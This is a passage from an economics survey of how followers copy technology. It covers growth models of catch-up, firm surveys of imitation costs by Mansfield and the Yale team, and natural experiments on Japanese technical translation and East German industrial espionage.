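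Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, let individual firms decide how much to spend on adopting foreign techniques. A firm weighs the cost of adoption against the profit from one more product, which corrupt officials may take or waste. In the long run the country's technology settles at this share of the frontier:

q* = (θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g)))^(1/ε)

Here θ is absorptive capacity, β is the chance that a firm keeps its profit, π is the profit on each product, Γ is the cost of adoption and ρ is people's impatience. The exponent depends on ε, which measures how much easier adoption becomes for a country further behind. Doubling absorptive capacity doubles the country's relative level if ε is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if ε is 2, because the country then loses more of the advantage of backwardness as it catches up.

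Better schools or safer property rights speed up the country's growth for a while and raise its position permanently, but in the long run it still grows at the frontier's rate. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson note that the world distribution of income has been largely stable since the 1950s, apart from large swings in individual countries. That fits their model, but South Korea's rise and Argentina's decline must then come from changes in θ, β or something else on the list. If a country's position changed greatly while all of these stayed the same, that would be evidence against the model.

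### Falling further behind

In all of these models, a follower that lags badly eventually keeps pace with the leader, because borrowing technology becomes very easy when the gap is large. In the 2026 model it becomes almost free. This seems doubtful for a country with few engineers and hardly any secondary schools, which may find a modern chemical plant harder to copy the further behind it is.

Benhabib and Spiegel therefore compared two forms of diffusion. In both, a country's productivity grows through its own research at rate *r* and through borrowing at a rate that depends on *c*, and schooling raises both. They differ in how the contribution of borrowing to growth depends on x, the follower's share of the leader's level:

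- Nelson–Phelps form: c(1/x − 1), which rises without limit as the follower falls behind
- Logistic form: c(1 − x), which can never exceed c

With the logistic form, a follower can keep up only if *c* + *r* is greater than the leader's growth rate. Suppose that research alone makes the leader grow by 2 per cent a year and the follower by 0.5 per cent (*r*). If *c* is 3 per cent, the follower ends up at 67 per cent of the leader's level under the Nelson–Phelps form and 50 per cent under the logistic form, so the choice of form matters only moderately. If *c* is 1 per cent, the follower ends up at 40 per cent under the Nelson–Phelps form. Under the logistic form it can't grow faster than 1.5 per cent a year, so its share of the leader's level shrinks towards zero.

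The models differ in whether the easiest technologies are nearly free to copy. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, the cost of copying falls to zero for a follower that has copied almost nothing. Benhabib and Spiegel show that a minimum cost, which even the most backward country must pay, produces the logistic result. A follower that can't invest enough to cover that minimum at the leader's pace falls further behind.

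They tested the two forms on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, using total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour don't explain. In their equation, a number *s* is −1 for the Nelson–Phelps form and 1 for the logistic. They estimated *s* at 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether they allowed for some growth unrelated to schooling. Both estimates were above zero at the 10 per cent significance level and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1, which favours the logistic form.

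From these estimates they calculated that adults in a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below this threshold, and in 22 of them productivity grew more slowly than in the United States over the next 35 years. By 1995 increased schooling in the United States had raised the threshold to 1.95 years, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

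This is a better test of social capability than most, because schooling in 1960 can't be a result of growth after 1960, but it is still not strong evidence. Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledge that the count of 22 out of 27 is not a formal test, and they had derived the threshold from the same countries' growth. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, their estimate of *s* was near 1 but too imprecise to exclude zero. When they allowed for unrelated growth, their best estimate implied that schooling reduced a country's own innovation, which they found implausible, though the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. They calculated the threshold from the version without that allowance. Poorly schooled countries in 1960 also had other problems, and the schooling measure may partly reflect those. If countries below the threshold regularly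 caught up without first improving their schools, or whatever else raises *c*, the logistic account would be wrong.

Other studies also conclude that catching up can stop short or fail altogether, but they give different reasons. In a model by the economist Nancy Stokey, an economy may stagnate at a minimal level of technology that doesn't depend on the frontier. In the model, a change of policy can set off a growth miracle, and policies that bring in foreign technology speed up growth much more than education subsidies. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* reports strong evidence of diffusion between countries but not of full convergence, and attributes the lasting differences in productivity to geography and institutions.

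### From copying to inventing

Benhabib and Spiegel use the Nelson–Phelps form to work out whether a follower with a fixed number of skilled people should have them copy or invent. Let *x* be the follower's technology level as a share of the leader's. If a skilled person adds *c* × (1/*x* − 1) to growth by copying and *g* by inventing, everyone should copy until *x* reaches *c*/(*c* + *g*), and invent after that. If *c* is four times *g*, the switch comes at 80 per cent of the leader's level.

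The switch is abrupt because the model has no diminishing returns. The tenth engineer assigned to copying adds as much as the first, and an engineer can change jobs without losing any skill. A real company would probably do some of both throughout.

The institutions that helped a country copy may also make it harder to switch from copying to innovating. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) starts from the observation that talented managers matter more for innovation than for adoption. A country far from the frontier can do well by keeping its existing firms and managers in place and having them invest as much as possible. Nearer the frontier, it does better to replace weak managers and let new firms displace old ones, even if that means less investment.

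An invented example shows the trade-off. Each year a country's technology is the sum of a part copied from the frontier and a part retained from its own previous level. Under the investment strategy, the country copies 5 per cent of the frontier and retains 95 per cent of its previous level. Under the innovation strategy, it copies only 2 per cent but retains all of its previous level. The frontier grows by 2 per cent a year. The investment strategy gives faster growth until the country reaches 60 per cent of the frontier, after which the innovation strategy does. A country that never switches gets stuck at 71 per cent of the frontier, but it eventually converges to the frontier if it switches.

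Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) point out, in a working-paper version of the same article, that a country can also switch too soon. Limits on competition and subsidies for investment may therefore speed up growth at an early stage. But the firms that benefit have money and a reason to bribe politicians to keep these policies, so a measure that helped when the country was at 40 per cent of the frontier may still be in force at 70 per cent.

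This model adds politics to Gerschenkron's account of substitutes. Protected firms and state-directed investment can stand in for missing capital markets but later hold back growth. That could explain why Japan's income per head stopped gaining on America's in the early 1990s, but so could a lack of technology left to copy, without any role for politics. Opening a stalled country's markets to competition should raise growth if protection was the problem, but not if the country had merely run out of technology to copy. The model would also fail if replacing weak managers helped growth as much in poor countries as in rich ones, since its result depends on talent mattering more for invention than for imitation.

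### How a follower overtakes

A follower that only borrows technology can't pass the leader. In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a follower that also does research can overtake the leader by innovating faster, but the model doesn't explain why a country that was behind would become the better innovator.

In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) explain how a follower can overtake a leader without being better at anything. Ordinary technical change favours the leader, since its workers have the most experience and improve fastest. Occasionally, though, a major new technology makes old experience much less useful. They argue that the new technology doesn't look like an improvement to people in the leading country at first, because they are so good at using the old one.

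Suppose workers in the leading country earn $20 an hour and make 10 units an hour with the old method, so labour costs $2 a unit. Beginners using the new method make only 6 units an hour, which would cost $3.33 each at the leader's wages, so no firm there would switch. In the follower country, wages are $10 an hour. Its inexperienced workers make only 4 units an hour with the old method, at $2.50 each, so they can't compete. With the new method they make 6 units an hour at $1.67 each and undercut the leader. If practice eventually raises the new method's output to 20 units an hour, the follower's industry will be far more productive than the leader's, and its wages can rise too.

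In Brezis and colleagues' model, a follower overtakes the leader only if the wage difference is large, experience with the old method is of little use with the new one, and the new method is at first worse for people experienced with the old one but eventually becomes much better. They present leapfrogging as a response to occasional major changes in technology, so the model gives no reason to expect that followers usually overtake leaders.

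Veblen's railway companies knew that larger wagons were better but couldn't switch alone. In this model, the leader's firms choose sensibly given their current costs, but the country still loses its lead.

The model's result depends on the benefits of practice being shared across the national industry. No firm in the leading country will accept losses on the new method if its competitors can learn from its experience for free. A large firm that kept most of the benefit might accept a few years of losses, in which case its country would keep the lead. The same could happen if a government paid for the early practice. The model would not explain past changes in leadership if leaders usually lost their position to technologies that were cheaper for them from the start, or that they had adopted first. A follower's low wages would also matter much less in an industry whose main expense is machinery.

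### Who pays to go first

If knowledge flows to followers for free, a firm might do best to wait for someone else to invent. Benhabib and Spiegel raise this problem for the Nelson–Phelps model and conclude that firms will invent only if imitation costs something or inventing brings some advantage. They mention a model by Eeckhout and Jovanovic in which imitators can use a technology only after a delay, which is enough to make innovators want to keep their lead.

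Arrow's 1962 paper, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argues that inventors face another problem besides cheap copying, which is that information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Firms therefore tend to spend less on invention than would be best for society.

How much copying reduces spending on invention depends on how long the copy takes as well as what it costs. Suppose an invention earns $10 million a month until a copy appears and nothing afterwards. A firm will spend up to $100 million on inventing it if copying takes ten months, but only up to $40 million if copying takes four, even if the copy costs the same.

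Rivals don't always copy an invention, even when copying is cheap. Suppose a copy costs $20 million, but competition with the inventor would leave the copier only $15 million of profit before subtracting that cost. No rival will copy it, and the inventor keeps the market despite the low imitation cost ratio. Arrow's problem is most serious when copying is both quick and profitable and the inventor has no patent, secret process or loyal customers. The argument would be weakened if firms in an industry with none of these protections spent heavily on invention even though copies appeared at once.

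Barro and Sala-i-Martin reach a similar conclusion for countries. When property rights in ideas are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much to copy. Followers may eventually be worse off because they have less to copy.

Going first can be unrewarding even in a country that invents nothing. In *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik (2003) consider an entrepreneur in a poor country who wants to make something that foreigners already make. The technique exists, but nobody knows whether local workers, suppliers and roads will allow a profit until someone tries. The entrepreneur bears the loss if the business fails, but neighbours copy it if it succeeds.

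Suppose a trial costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of success. A success is worth $20 million to the country, but the pioneer earns only $5 million before competitors arrive. On average, the trial is worth $2 million to the country but only $500,000 to the pioneer, which is less than it costs, so nobody tries. A patent wouldn't help, because the product isn't new to the world.

Hausmann and Rodrik pointed out that countries with similar resources export different things. Bangladesh sold many hats and Pakistan many footballs, for example, and differences in labour or climate do not readily explain why. Hausmann and Rodrik took this as a sign that somebody in each country had happened to discover that one product was profitable. They recommended that governments support pioneers but withdraw help from ventures that fail, which is hard for governments to do consistently.

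Their argument is that success abroad proves a product can be made, but may leave a follower unsure whether making it at home will be profitable. This explains a shortage of pioneers only if local costs are too uncertain for firms to predict profits from foreign data, and if local imitators quickly enter the pioneer's market. Differences in what countries export are only suggestive evidence, because an old trading link or one large foreign buyer could produce the same pattern.

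### Whether trailing firms try harder

A firm that already leads a market has something to lose by replacing its own product. Jennifer Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modelled a race between an established monopolist and a challenger to invent a product that would take over the whole market. More research raises a firm's chance of early success but never guarantees it. She found that the monopolist spends less on research than the challenger, so the challenger is more likely to win.

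If the monopolist earns $40 million a year from the old product and the new one would bring in $100 million, success is worth an extra $100 million a year to the challenger but only $60 million to the monopolist. The monopolist would lose its $40 million if the challenger won, but it keeps that income until someone succeeds, and its own research shortens that period.

This result depends on the timing of the invention being uncertain. If the challenger were certain to succeed tomorrow unless the monopolist invented the product first, the monopolist would lose its old profits either way and would have as much at stake as the challenger. The result can also reverse if the old product would still sell after the new one appeared. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist, so the monopolist may then have more to lose from the challenger's success than the challenger has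 to gain.

Josh Lerner (1997) looked for this pattern in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, a study of computer disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988. These firms competed for customers by storing more data in a given space, so Lerner could use storage density to identify the leader. He found that firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader itself.

That fits Reinganum's prediction, but it also fits the older idea that catching up is easier than leading. A trailing firm can raise the density of its drives by copying what the leader already sells, and a measure of progress in density won't necessarily distinguish copying from invention. To separate the two, a researcher would have to look only at drives that beat the best on the market. If trailing firms produced more than their share of those, imitation couldn't be the reason. It would also help to know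 what firms spent on research, since Reinganum's model is about research effort and a firm can improve quickly without spending much.

Disk drives may not be typical either, because buyers could compare the products easily and a new leader could win customers within a product generation. Where customers are slow to leave, a challenger gains less from a better product and has less reason to develop one. In some models of races, firms far behind give up because their chance of winning no longer justifies the expense. If real firms do the same, small gaps would tend to close and large ones would tend to last, and an average over all the trailing firms in an industry would hide the difference.

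## Surveys of firms

In the growth models, a follower's prospects depend on how much copying costs and whether it gets more expensive near the frontier. National statistics don't measure either, so economists have asked firms. Some collected costs for particular products, while others asked research managers what copying usually costs in their industry.

### Mansfield's 48 products

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner conducted the 1981 study that found an average imitation cost ratio of about 0.65. They chose major firms in the northeastern United States more or less at random, then chose from the products those firms had recently introduced. The sample had 19 chemical products, 16 drugs, 10 electronic products and 3 machines, according to *コピーの実態* (西村, 2018), a Japanese review by Yoichiro Nishimura of research on copying. Rivals had already copied 34 of the 48 products, so the cost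 figures for those came from experience. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what a copy would cost.

The cost ratio varied widely across products and was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of them. In 西村's breakdown, four copies cost less than a fifth of the original and seven cost at least as much. On average, copying took about 0.70 times as long as the original innovation, but this ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half the products. Products that were expensive to copy were usually slow to copy too, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratios.

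The seven expensive copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield found that in many of these cases, rivals lacked the innovator's tacit knowledge and had to build up their own.

The study could explain much of the remaining variation. The ratio was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point of the innovator's spending on a product that went to research. A product with research at 50 per cent of its cost would therefore have a ratio about 20 points lower than one with research at 20 per cent. That makes sense if research is the part of the work that an imitator can most easily skip. Drugs that needed clinical trials had a ratio about 31 points higher, presumably because the imitator had to run trials as well. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, adds that the ratio was about 54 points lower when the product was a new use for an existing material that another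 firm had patented, perhaps because an imitator could simply buy the material.

Mansfield timed the imitator from the start of its own applied research, whenever that was, so the time ratio does not measure how long after the original the copy appeared. Suppose an innovator takes five years and a copier takes three and a half, which gives a time ratio of 0.70. The copy appears three and a half years after the original if the copier starts when the original goes on sale, but only two years after it if the copier starts 18 months earlier.

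### What the 65 per cent includes

Innovators and imitators both have to pay for plant, equipment and start-up, so counting these costs pulls Mansfield's ratio towards 1. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that 50 American firms spent 43 per cent of the cost of an innovation on research, specifications and prototypes, and 57 per cent on equipment and start-up. An imitator that spent as much as the innovator on equipment and start-up, and 65 per cent as much in total, would have spent less than a fifth as much on research, specifications and prototypes. The true share was probably higher, since an imitator may also save on the factory and on persuading customers that they need the product. Anyone comparing the costs of AI companies also has to decide whether to count chips and data centres.

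Mansfield's definition of cost covers work on the product and doesn't mention projects that the innovator abandoned. In a separate study of the returns on 17 innovations, he and his colleagues added the cost of research that never led to a product, so they probably left it out here. Leaving it out makes innovation look cheaper than it was and raises the ratio. If the innovator spent another 50 cents on failures for every dollar spent on a success, a ratio of 0.65 would fall to 0.43. But imitators fail too, and a firm that tried to copy a product and gave up would not be among the 34 actual copies.

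Mansfield counted only legal imitation, so the ratio would be lower for a follower that stole the technology or worked in a country where nobody enforces the patent. Licensing hardly affected the result, because only one imitator in the sample had bought the technology from the innovator.

The 14 estimates are less reliable than the 34 actual costs. An innovator may overrate its own know-how or forget problems that a newcomer would run into. If the estimates were too high by 0.2 on average, the overall ratio would fall by only about 0.06. Leaving out the 14 products might have been worse, because Mansfield found that rivals were more likely to copy a product within four years if it was cheap to copy. The 34 copied products were therefore probably cheaper to copy than new products in general.

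Firms had patented about 70 per cent of the products, more than half had cost over $1 million to develop, and 12 had cost over $5 million. 西村 describes them as important innovations for the firms concerned, not marginal improvements. But an innovation can be important to a firm without opening up a new field, so the average may not apply to breakthroughs that do. The ratio was below 0.80 for 70 per cent of the 20 products that had cost less than $1 million, and for 61 per cent of the 28 more expensive ones. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

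### How much patents add

Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent. The median was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery.

Patents often did little to hinder imitation, but for some products their effect was large. Mansfield estimates that, of 33 products, a patent added less than 20 per cent to the cost of copying 23 but at least doubled it for six. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the products, but by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

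A patent can also help a copier, because the application must disclose how the invention works. The firms thought patents would have made two of the unpatented products quicker and cheaper to copy. They thought a patent would generally have added only about 6 per cent to the cost of copying an unpatented product, which helps to explain why they had not applied for one.

Firms outside the drug industry said they would have introduced more than three quarters of their patented products without a patent. Arrow's worry that cheap copying discourages invention therefore seems to apply mainly to drugs. The firms were answering a hypothetical question, but patent holders have little reason to understate how much patents matter.

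### The Yale survey

Mansfield's sample was small and covered four industries. The Yale survey, reported by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), covered far more of manufacturing. They received answers from 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, about 42 per cent of those they approached. Each executive described what was typical of the industry, and so could answer without revealing their own firm's secrets.

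The executives estimated the cost of duplicating a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market, choosing from ranges expressed as a percentage of the innovator's spending on research and development (R&D). They also chose from ranges for the time it would take. The table's cost and time columns show the range for the middle industry when industries are ranked by their median answer. The third column counts the industries, out of 127, where the median answer was either above 75 per cent or that nobody could duplicate the innovation in time.

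| Innovation | Cost of copying, % of innovator's R&D | Industries above 75% | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major product, patented | 76–100 | 105 | 1–3 years |
| Major product, unpatented | 51–75 | 51 | 1–3 years |
| Typical product, patented | 51–75 | 43 | 1–3 years |
| Typical product, unpatented | 26–50 | 20 | 6–12 months |
| Major process, patented | 76–100 | 102 | 1–3 years |
| Major process, unpatented | 51–75 | 57 | 1–3 years |
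| Typical process, patented | 51–75 | 49 | 1–3 years |
| Typical process, unpatented | 51–75 | 18 | 6–12 months |

Followers save less on important innovations than on ordinary ones. In a third of the industries, the median executive thought copying a major patented product would cost more than the original R&D or could not be done in time. Their answers don't test Barro and Sala-i-Martin's assumption about rising costs, because the executives were not describing copiers at different distances from the leader.

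Mansfield's average of 0.65 falls in the middle of the most common range in the table. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because he collected costs for particular products, while the Yale team collected opinions about whole industries. The agreement also makes it less likely that Mansfield's ratio was high only because he counted factories and marketing, since the Yale percentages are relative to R&D alone. But if some executives included the copier's factory in the cost of duplication and compared the total with the innovator's R&D, their percentages would be too high.

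Levin and colleagues also calculated how much patents added to the cost of copying, and found larger effects than Mansfield had. Patents added 40 percentage points for drugs and 25 to 30 points for chemical products, but only 7 to 15 points in electronics. These figures are percentages of the innovator's cost, whereas Mansfield's firms estimated the percentage increase in the imitator's cost. If a copy costs half as much as the original, a 30 per cent increase in the imitator's cost equals only 15 points.

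Some products, including guided missiles, welding apparatus and machinery for making food, were expensive to copy with or without a patent. Levin and colleagues suggest that these products are so complex that a rival can't easily learn how to make one by taking it apart.

The cost estimates are less precise than they appear in the table. Executives in the same industry disagreed so much about the cost of copying that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. They agreed more about how long copying takes, and nearly all the differences in time were significant. Many industries had only one or two respondents, and the survey left out firms without publicly traded securities, which include many start-ups.

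High costs don't always delay copying, because rivals may be more eager to copy something important. 西村 describes a study by Lee, Smith and Grimm of 82 new products in brewing, long-distance telephone services and personal computers, in which experts rated how far each product departed from earlier ones. Rivals copied the more radical products more often and more quickly. Lee, Smith and Grimm had expected the opposite, since radical products would be harder to evaluate. They suggested that firms may copy such products for fear of falling too far behind. The study covered only three industries, but it is a reason not to infer a lag from the difficulty of the work alone.

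### Secrecy and head starts

A follower can't start copying until it knows there is something to copy. In 1985, Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers how soon rivals learned of their decisions to develop a new product or process. By 西村's account, rivals took 12 to 18 months on average, and less than six months in a fifth of cases. Information leaked through suppliers, customers and patent applications, and rivals could take a finished product apart. They learned about new products sooner than about new processes.

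Rivals also learned fairly quickly how a new product worked. Levin and colleagues cite Mansfield's results for ten industries, and in nine of them the median firm estimated that this took six to twelve months. In the Yale survey, however, copying a major innovation usually took one to three years. A rival that understands a product still has to design its own version, build it and get it to customers.

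The leader can profit during that time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Yale executives rated a head start 5.4 for protecting the returns from new products and 5.1 for new processes. They rated patents only 4.3 and 3.5. The rating for a head start was almost unrelated to how long copying took or what it cost. Levin and colleagues thought this made sense, because a firm that is first to market may earn good returns even if copying is fairly quick and cheap.

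Secrecy seems to have become more important after the 1983 Yale survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported on the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, in which managers at 1,478 American industrial laboratories estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively. Secrecy and lead time each protected just over half of new products, and patents protected the smallest share of any major method. For new processes, secrecy came clearly first.

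Cohen and colleagues compared the two surveys using only large firms in 33 industries that appeared in both. Secrecy ranked first or second among ways to protect new products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number of industries rose from 12 to 31. Managers also worried more than before about what patents disclose, and 24 per cent named disclosure as their main reason for not patenting a recent invention.

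Some of this change may come from the question format, since the Yale team used a scale of effectiveness and the Carnegie Mellon team asked for percentages. But the format probably doesn't explain the whole change, because firms also rated secrecy well ahead of patents for new products in a smaller government survey in 1995, which used a scale more like Yale's. The results may not apply outside the United States. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time ranked secrecy last among the major methods and patents near the top.

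Neither survey measured whether secrecy made copying more expensive. If it did, Mansfield's ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost would be too low for later decades, because all 48 of his products dated from 1976 or earlier, 28 of them from 1970 to 1976.

### Who is doing the copying

The cost of using someone else's technology depends heavily on the firm using it. In a 1988 article, Mansfield compared 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the same industries. Each firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985, separately for products based on its own technology and products based on technology developed elsewhere. Many of the products based on outside technology imitated existing products in important respects.

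When Japanese firms used outside technology, they took about 25 per cent less time and spent about 50 per cent less money than when they used their own. American firms saved almost nothing overall. They saved on development, but commercialising a product based on outside technology cost them about as much as commercialising one based on their own, and took longer. The Japanese firms were no faster or cheaper than the American firms when both used their own technology, so general efficiency can't explain the difference.

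Mansfield thought the Japanese firms were more willing to redesign an imported idea and reduce its production cost. American firms relied more on marketing to distinguish their version. In a larger sample of 50 firms from each country, the Japanese firms devoted about two thirds of their R&D to improving processes and one third to improving products, while the American firms did the reverse. A firm that has spent years improving its factories may find it easier to make another company's product cheaply.

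These results seem to conflict with the 1981 study, in which American imitators spent about a third less than innovators, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 1981 study compared two firms making versions of the same product, while the 1988 study compared different products made by the same firm. The Japanese figure of 50 per cent is therefore not directly comparable to Mansfield's imitation cost ratio of 0.65. American firms may have taken on harder projects when they used outside technology, or they may have been expensive innovators in the first place.

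Transferring know-how costs money even when the company that has it is willing to share it. David Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, studied 26 projects in which companies transferred manufacturing technology to plants abroad. The costs of passing on and absorbing the know-how included engineers' time, training and fixing problems before production began. They averaged 19 per cent of total project costs, ranging from 2 to 59 per cent, and tended to be lower when the company had transferred the same technology before.

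Teece's figure is a share of the cost of a new plant, so it can't be compared directly with Mansfield's ratio. But it shows that a firm with access to a design and the people behind it still has to spend a substantial amount learning to use it. A rival without the owner's help would have to work out some of this alone, and might not know which details mattered.

Better documentation would presumably make this learning cheaper, but it may help a technology's owner more than its rivals. 西村 reports a study by Zander and Kogut of 35 major Swedish innovations. Companies transferred a technology internally faster when it was easy to write down and teach, but neither trait had a statistically significant effect on how soon competitors copied it. With only 35 innovations, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

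### Why a copier needs its own research

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a reason for these differences between followers in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), the article that introduced absorptive capacity. Economists had mostly treated research as a way to produce new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal argued that it also builds this ability to use what others have discovered. In a simplified version of their model, the knowledge a firm gains is

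z = M + γ(θR + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of R that leaks out, and T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with M.

Suppose that rivals have done 100 units of research, half of it has leaked, and T is zero. A firm that does 10 units of research and absorbs a fifth of what leaked (γ = 0.2) gains 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 units of knowledge. If it doubles its research to 20 units and γ rises to 0.4, it gains 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 units. The extra 10 units of research add 20 units of knowledge, half of them from rivals. If a firm that does no research has a γ of zero, it gains nothing, however much leaks.

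A firm has more reason to keep a laboratory if the laboratory lets it use its rivals' results, which complicates the argument that leaks of knowledge discourage research. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can therefore lead firms to do more research overall. This is less likely when outside knowledge is so easy to use that firms don't need a laboratory to understand it.

Executives in the Yale survey rated a firm's own independent R&D as the most effective way to learn about rivals' technology, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. Taking the rival's product apart came second for products, at 4.8, and licensing came second for processes, at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored only about 4. One manager told Levin and colleagues that finding out what a competitor had done could also benefit parts of the firm's own programme unrelated to copying.

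Mansfield likewise found that firms that spend heavily on R&D tend to adopt other firms' technology sooner, and that countries that do so start making other countries' new products sooner. This is weaker support, because they may also be richer or better managed. A better test would compare firms with similar money and managers but different research experience as they tried to copy the same product.

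Mansfield's ratio also leaves out the cost of building absorptive capacity. He counted an imitator's costs only from the start of applied research on the copy, which excluded the years of earlier work that had taught its engineers the field. If a firm spends $65 million to copy a product that cost $100 million to develop, but could do so only because of $200 million of earlier research, the measured ratio is still 0.65. A newcomer might have to repeat much of that research before it could start on the copy, even though an accountant would spread the cost over several products.

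Perhaps only a few firms can copy a given innovation. Executives in the Yale survey most often thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation in their industry and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. In 27 of 129 industries, the median executive thought that no more than two firms could duplicate a major new product.

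## Natural experiments and case histories of copied technologies

The firms in Mansfield's sample that copied a product had chosen to do so, probably because they expected it to be feasible. That makes it hard to tell how much they owed to the innovator's knowledge rather than to their own engineers. Three studies avoid much of this problem by using natural experiments, in which a government's decision or a political quarrel changed a follower's access to a leader's knowledge. The researchers measured exports, output or productivity, so we can't calculate an imitation cost ratio from their results.

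### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870, a Japanese mill owner could read almost nothing in his own language about how a British cotton mill worked. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 per cent of technical books then were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

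Japanese translators had no words for things like telegraphs, and two translators could invent different words for the same thing. The government had an institute compile an English–Japanese dictionary, published in 1862, and a much larger dictionary followed in 1871. Most of the subsequent translators of technical books were government employees. Japan's national library has 706 technical books in Japanese published by the end of 1880 and 2,823 published by the end of 1890.

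Japan's first cotton-spinning mill shows how slow it could be to copy a technology without technical books in a language the founder could read. Its founder, Ishikawa Masatatsu, knew Dutch but not English, so he waited a year for someone to translate an English book on spinning into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord had hired him as an adviser.

To estimate the effect of the translations, Juhász and colleagues compared industries that had a lot to learn from British inventions, such as spinning, with industries that had little to learn, such as charcoal burning. They measured this by comparing the words in English manuals for each industry with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If *m* and *p* are the two lists of word frequencies, with common words given less weight, an industry's score is

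(m · p) / (|m| |p|)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, at 0.146, and lead had one of the lowest, at 0.007.

Between the early 1880s and about 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. In the rest of the world, high-scoring industries on average had slower export growth, so a worldwide boom in these industries doesn't explain the Japanese result. Regions that spoke one of the four well-documented languages had a more favourable relationship between score and export growth than other regions did, but by my reading of the coefficients it was still close to zero.

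The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn from Britain than in other industries. By about 1890 they were growing faster in those industries, and by 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade, the difference was unmistakable.

However, Japan did more than translate books. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 per cent in 1874 to 91 per cent in 1890, and the government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. Engineers and literate workers may have helped a spinning mill more than a charcoal burner, in which case the estimate includes some of their effect. The score also explains only about a tenth of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries. Juhász and colleagues consider technical knowledge in the local language necessary but not sufficient. China had more than 30,000 technical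 books by the early 1960s, but its growth didn't speed up until after 1976.

The translations probably cost Japan less than foreign staff and education did. Foreign staff took about 2 per cent of government spending in 1876, and education took 11 per cent in 1880. Japan could afford this because its land tax raised eight times as much revenue per head as China's government collected.

### What East German spies were worth

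Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and East Germany relied increasingly on theft. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of everything its informants in the West sent back, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate how much espionage raised East German productivity between 1970 and 1989.

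Glitz and Meyersson assigned about 150,000 items of information to 16 sectors of the economy, using the keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to each item. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more information. They allowed for patenting in both countries and for the size of the initial gap (Glitz and Meyersson 2017, working-paper version).

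The government may have sent spies after the technologies it was already spending most on, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also used the sudden loss of some informants, which is less likely to have depended on how a sector was doing. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other Western economies, as one would expect if the estimates reflect theft rather than some peculiarity of West German growth.

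Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return to this espionage at about 10 billion euros a year. The direction of the productivity effect is better established than its size, because the average effect was much smaller in their working paper. It put West German productivity 189 per cent above East Germany's in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, which would have lowered East Germany's relative productivity by only about 2 per cent.

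Both versions found that a few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and that sectors closer to the West German level gained most. The second result bears on Barro and Sala-i-Martin's assumption that borrowing gets harder near the frontier. The more advanced East German industries seem to have made more use of the stolen knowledge, perhaps because their engineers could understand it. But this result compares different sectors, so it doesn't show what happens to one sector as it catches up.

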